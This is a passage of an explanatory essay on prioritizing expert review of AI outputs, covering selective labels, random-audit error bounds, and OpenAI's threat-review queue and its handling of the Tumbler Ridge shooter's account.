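If the software has to learn how harmful each type is, it needs reviews for that purpose too. One solution is to rank items by an optimistic estimate, as Meta's bandit ranker does. Lykouris and Weng object that such an estimate includes only the possible benefit of a review for the item itself, and not the value of the label for later decisions.

The simulation mentioned in the first section, in which nobody reviewed the harmful type, shows how much this can matter. The harmful type was videos that stayed up for 1,000 periods, and the other type was text posts that stayed up for 10,000, half of them harmful. Deciding on a text post without a review lost 5,000 units on average. Reviewing a video could save only 1,000 units, even on the most optimistic estimate, so text posts always had the longer queue.

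But the labels would have been valuable. About 38,000 videos arrived during the simulation, and the software kept them all because it had no evidence against them. Removing them would have saved about 900 units each, or 34 million in total. By the paper's formula for statistical confidence, roughly 100 reviews would have been enough to establish that videos should be removed. Taking those reviews away from text posts would have lost at most 500,000 units.

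The proposed remedy reserves a place at the front of the queue for an item of a type that the software can't yet confidently classify as better kept or removed. Only one such item can wait at a time, which stops these reviews from taking over the queue. In the simulation, this version soon learned to remove the videos.

Compared with this version, the optimistic rule did worst when the videos it neglected stayed up for a moderate time. Misjudging videos did little harm if they disappeared very quickly, and videos that stayed up nearly as long as the text posts were reviewed even without a reserved place. Similarly, routine AI answers that people rely on for a few weeks could be neglected if the same expert also reviews AI-written code that stays in use for years.

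An organization could instead have some of its experts do only labeling. Lykouris and Weng argue that this wastes time when the mix of incoming items changes, because the number of labels needed changes too.

Real AI outputs don't fall neatly into two types. In a version of the method for such cases, reviewing one item also improves the estimates for items with similar features. This version groups items by how long they take to review, so the software doesn't need a separate queue for every type.

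All versions assume that reviewers are always right, that the software knows how long each item will stay in use, and that the harmfulness of each type doesn't change over time. The last assumption may fail whenever a company updates its AI model, because the new version can make different mistakes.

### A random audit of the rest

The reserved place in the review queue helps with types of output that the software already rates as uncertain. To estimate how many errors remain among the low-ranked outputs, an expert has to check a random sample of them.

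Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, and an expert reviews the 100 ranked highest and finds 40 errors. This result is little evidence of how many errors are in the other 9,900. The ranking may have put nearly every error at the top, or thousands may remain. This is again the problem of selective labels, and reviewing more outputs in ranked order would solve it only slowly.

The expert then draws 300 of the 9,900 at random and finds no errors. If 1% of the 9,900 were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and it would be smaller if the error rate were higher. The expert can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%, or about 99 undetected errors.

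For samples of about 30 or more without an error, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit:

| Random reviews, all without errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Undetected errors among 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Up to 990 |
| 60 | 5% | Up to 495 |
| 100 | 3% | Up to 297 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 99 |

With ten reviews, the expert couldn't rule out that a quarter of the outputs are wrong. To rule out ten or more errors among the outputs, the expert would have to review over 2,500 of them without finding an error.

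These are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true number of errors could be zero. If the expert found one error among the 300, the best estimate would be 33 errors in the 9,900, and the upper limit would rise to about 155.

The audit in this example takes three times as many reviews as the ranked list. An organization that can't do 300 reviews at once could audit ten outputs a week and reach the same sample size after 30 weeks. But it can combine the results only if the system and the questions people ask stay about the same. After a major update, the organization should start a new sample.

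An overall limit can also hide a weak area. If the 300 outputs are spread evenly over ten languages, each language has a sample of 30 and a limit of 10%. The audit does not show how serious the remaining errors are. The 99 could be spelling mistakes or wrong doses, so it is better to take a separate, larger sample of the outputs that could do the most damage.

The calculation assumes that the expert recognizes every error. An expert who notices only 80% of them can still find none in 300 outputs if the true error rate is about 1.25%, or about 124 errors in total. If the expert shares the model's misconception, they will miss the resulting errors however large the sample is. A second opinion adds little if it rests on the same misunderstanding, as with the two reviewers of the Urdu newspaper's post. It helps most if the second expert was trained elsewhere or uses a different method, such as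 running the code instead of reading it.

False alarms inflate the error count. An expert who wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs will report about three errors in an error-free sample of 300. Experts usually report few errors, so a second expert can check them all.

### OpenAI's queue for violent threats

OpenAI has described a queue in which people review conversations with an AI system. The reviewers look for dangerous users, not wrong answers, but they must make similar decisions about what needs attention.

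OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) explains that when the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small team that is trained on its usage policies and can ban accounts. If reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. At the time, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

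A later statement, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), describes in more detail how a case moves through review. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag conversations or accounts. Trained staff then look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time, and can dismiss the case, lower its priority or escalate it. A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk.

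In neither statement does OpenAI give the number of flags or explain how it decides which one a person sees first. Reach should hardly matter, because a private conversation usually has one reader. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its software sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier had underestimated the content's severity. If the software that flags threats also underestimates severity, a serious case can wait behind milder ones or never enter the queue, and ranking can't correct that error.

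### The account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

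The ranking was not at fault in the handling of this account. The case reached people with the power to act, so moving it up the queue would probably not have changed the outcome. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that an automated system flagged the shooter's descriptions of gun violence and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The Journal relied on anonymous sources for the debate, but OpenAI has confirmed that it detected the account and considered a referral.

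The failure was in the decision after review, particularly in OpenAI's rule for making it. The company later wrote to Canadian ministers that it had changed its criteria to allow for users who don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account to the police, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

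Explaining its high threshold, OpenAI told reporters that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). These harms from false alarms can be large. Suppose that one in 1,000 users with similar conversations would go on to attack someone, and that a police visit would prevent half of those attacks. The police would then have to visit 2,000 people to prevent one attack.

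Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people an attack would kill and how much harm the other visits would do. A test of imminence doesn't compare the two, so it can rule out a referral because an attack seems unlikely or distant, however many people might die. OpenAI's two public statements don't include the figures needed to calculate this.

A referral to the police might not have prevented this shooting. Castanet reported that the police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. But David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said the attack could have been prevented, and argued that companies shouldn't set their own thresholds for reporting to the police.

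In a separate failure, OpenAI found the shooter's second account only after her name became public, despite having a system for detecting banned users who return. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that she used the account for violent content for about eight months. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) cautions that the magazine does not disclose its sources.

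If the report is right, OpenAI missed many opportunities to review the case again. The system for finding repeat offenders failed, but it is unclear whether ranking failed too. The software may not have flagged the new conversations, or it may have flagged them and ranked them too low for anyone to see. In its letter, OpenAI disclosed that the account existed but not what it contained.

OpenAI may have made the same decision about similar accounts before it changed its criteria. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed to review previously flagged cases under the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this. Such a review would be a good use of experts' time, because the old decisions share a known flaw and the company already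 has a list of them.

Outsiders still can't check most of this. In April 2026, Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report (CityNews, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). In October, OpenAI challenged in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Victims and their families have filed more than three dozen lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's leaders knew the shooter was planning an attack, which the company denies. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases and keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).
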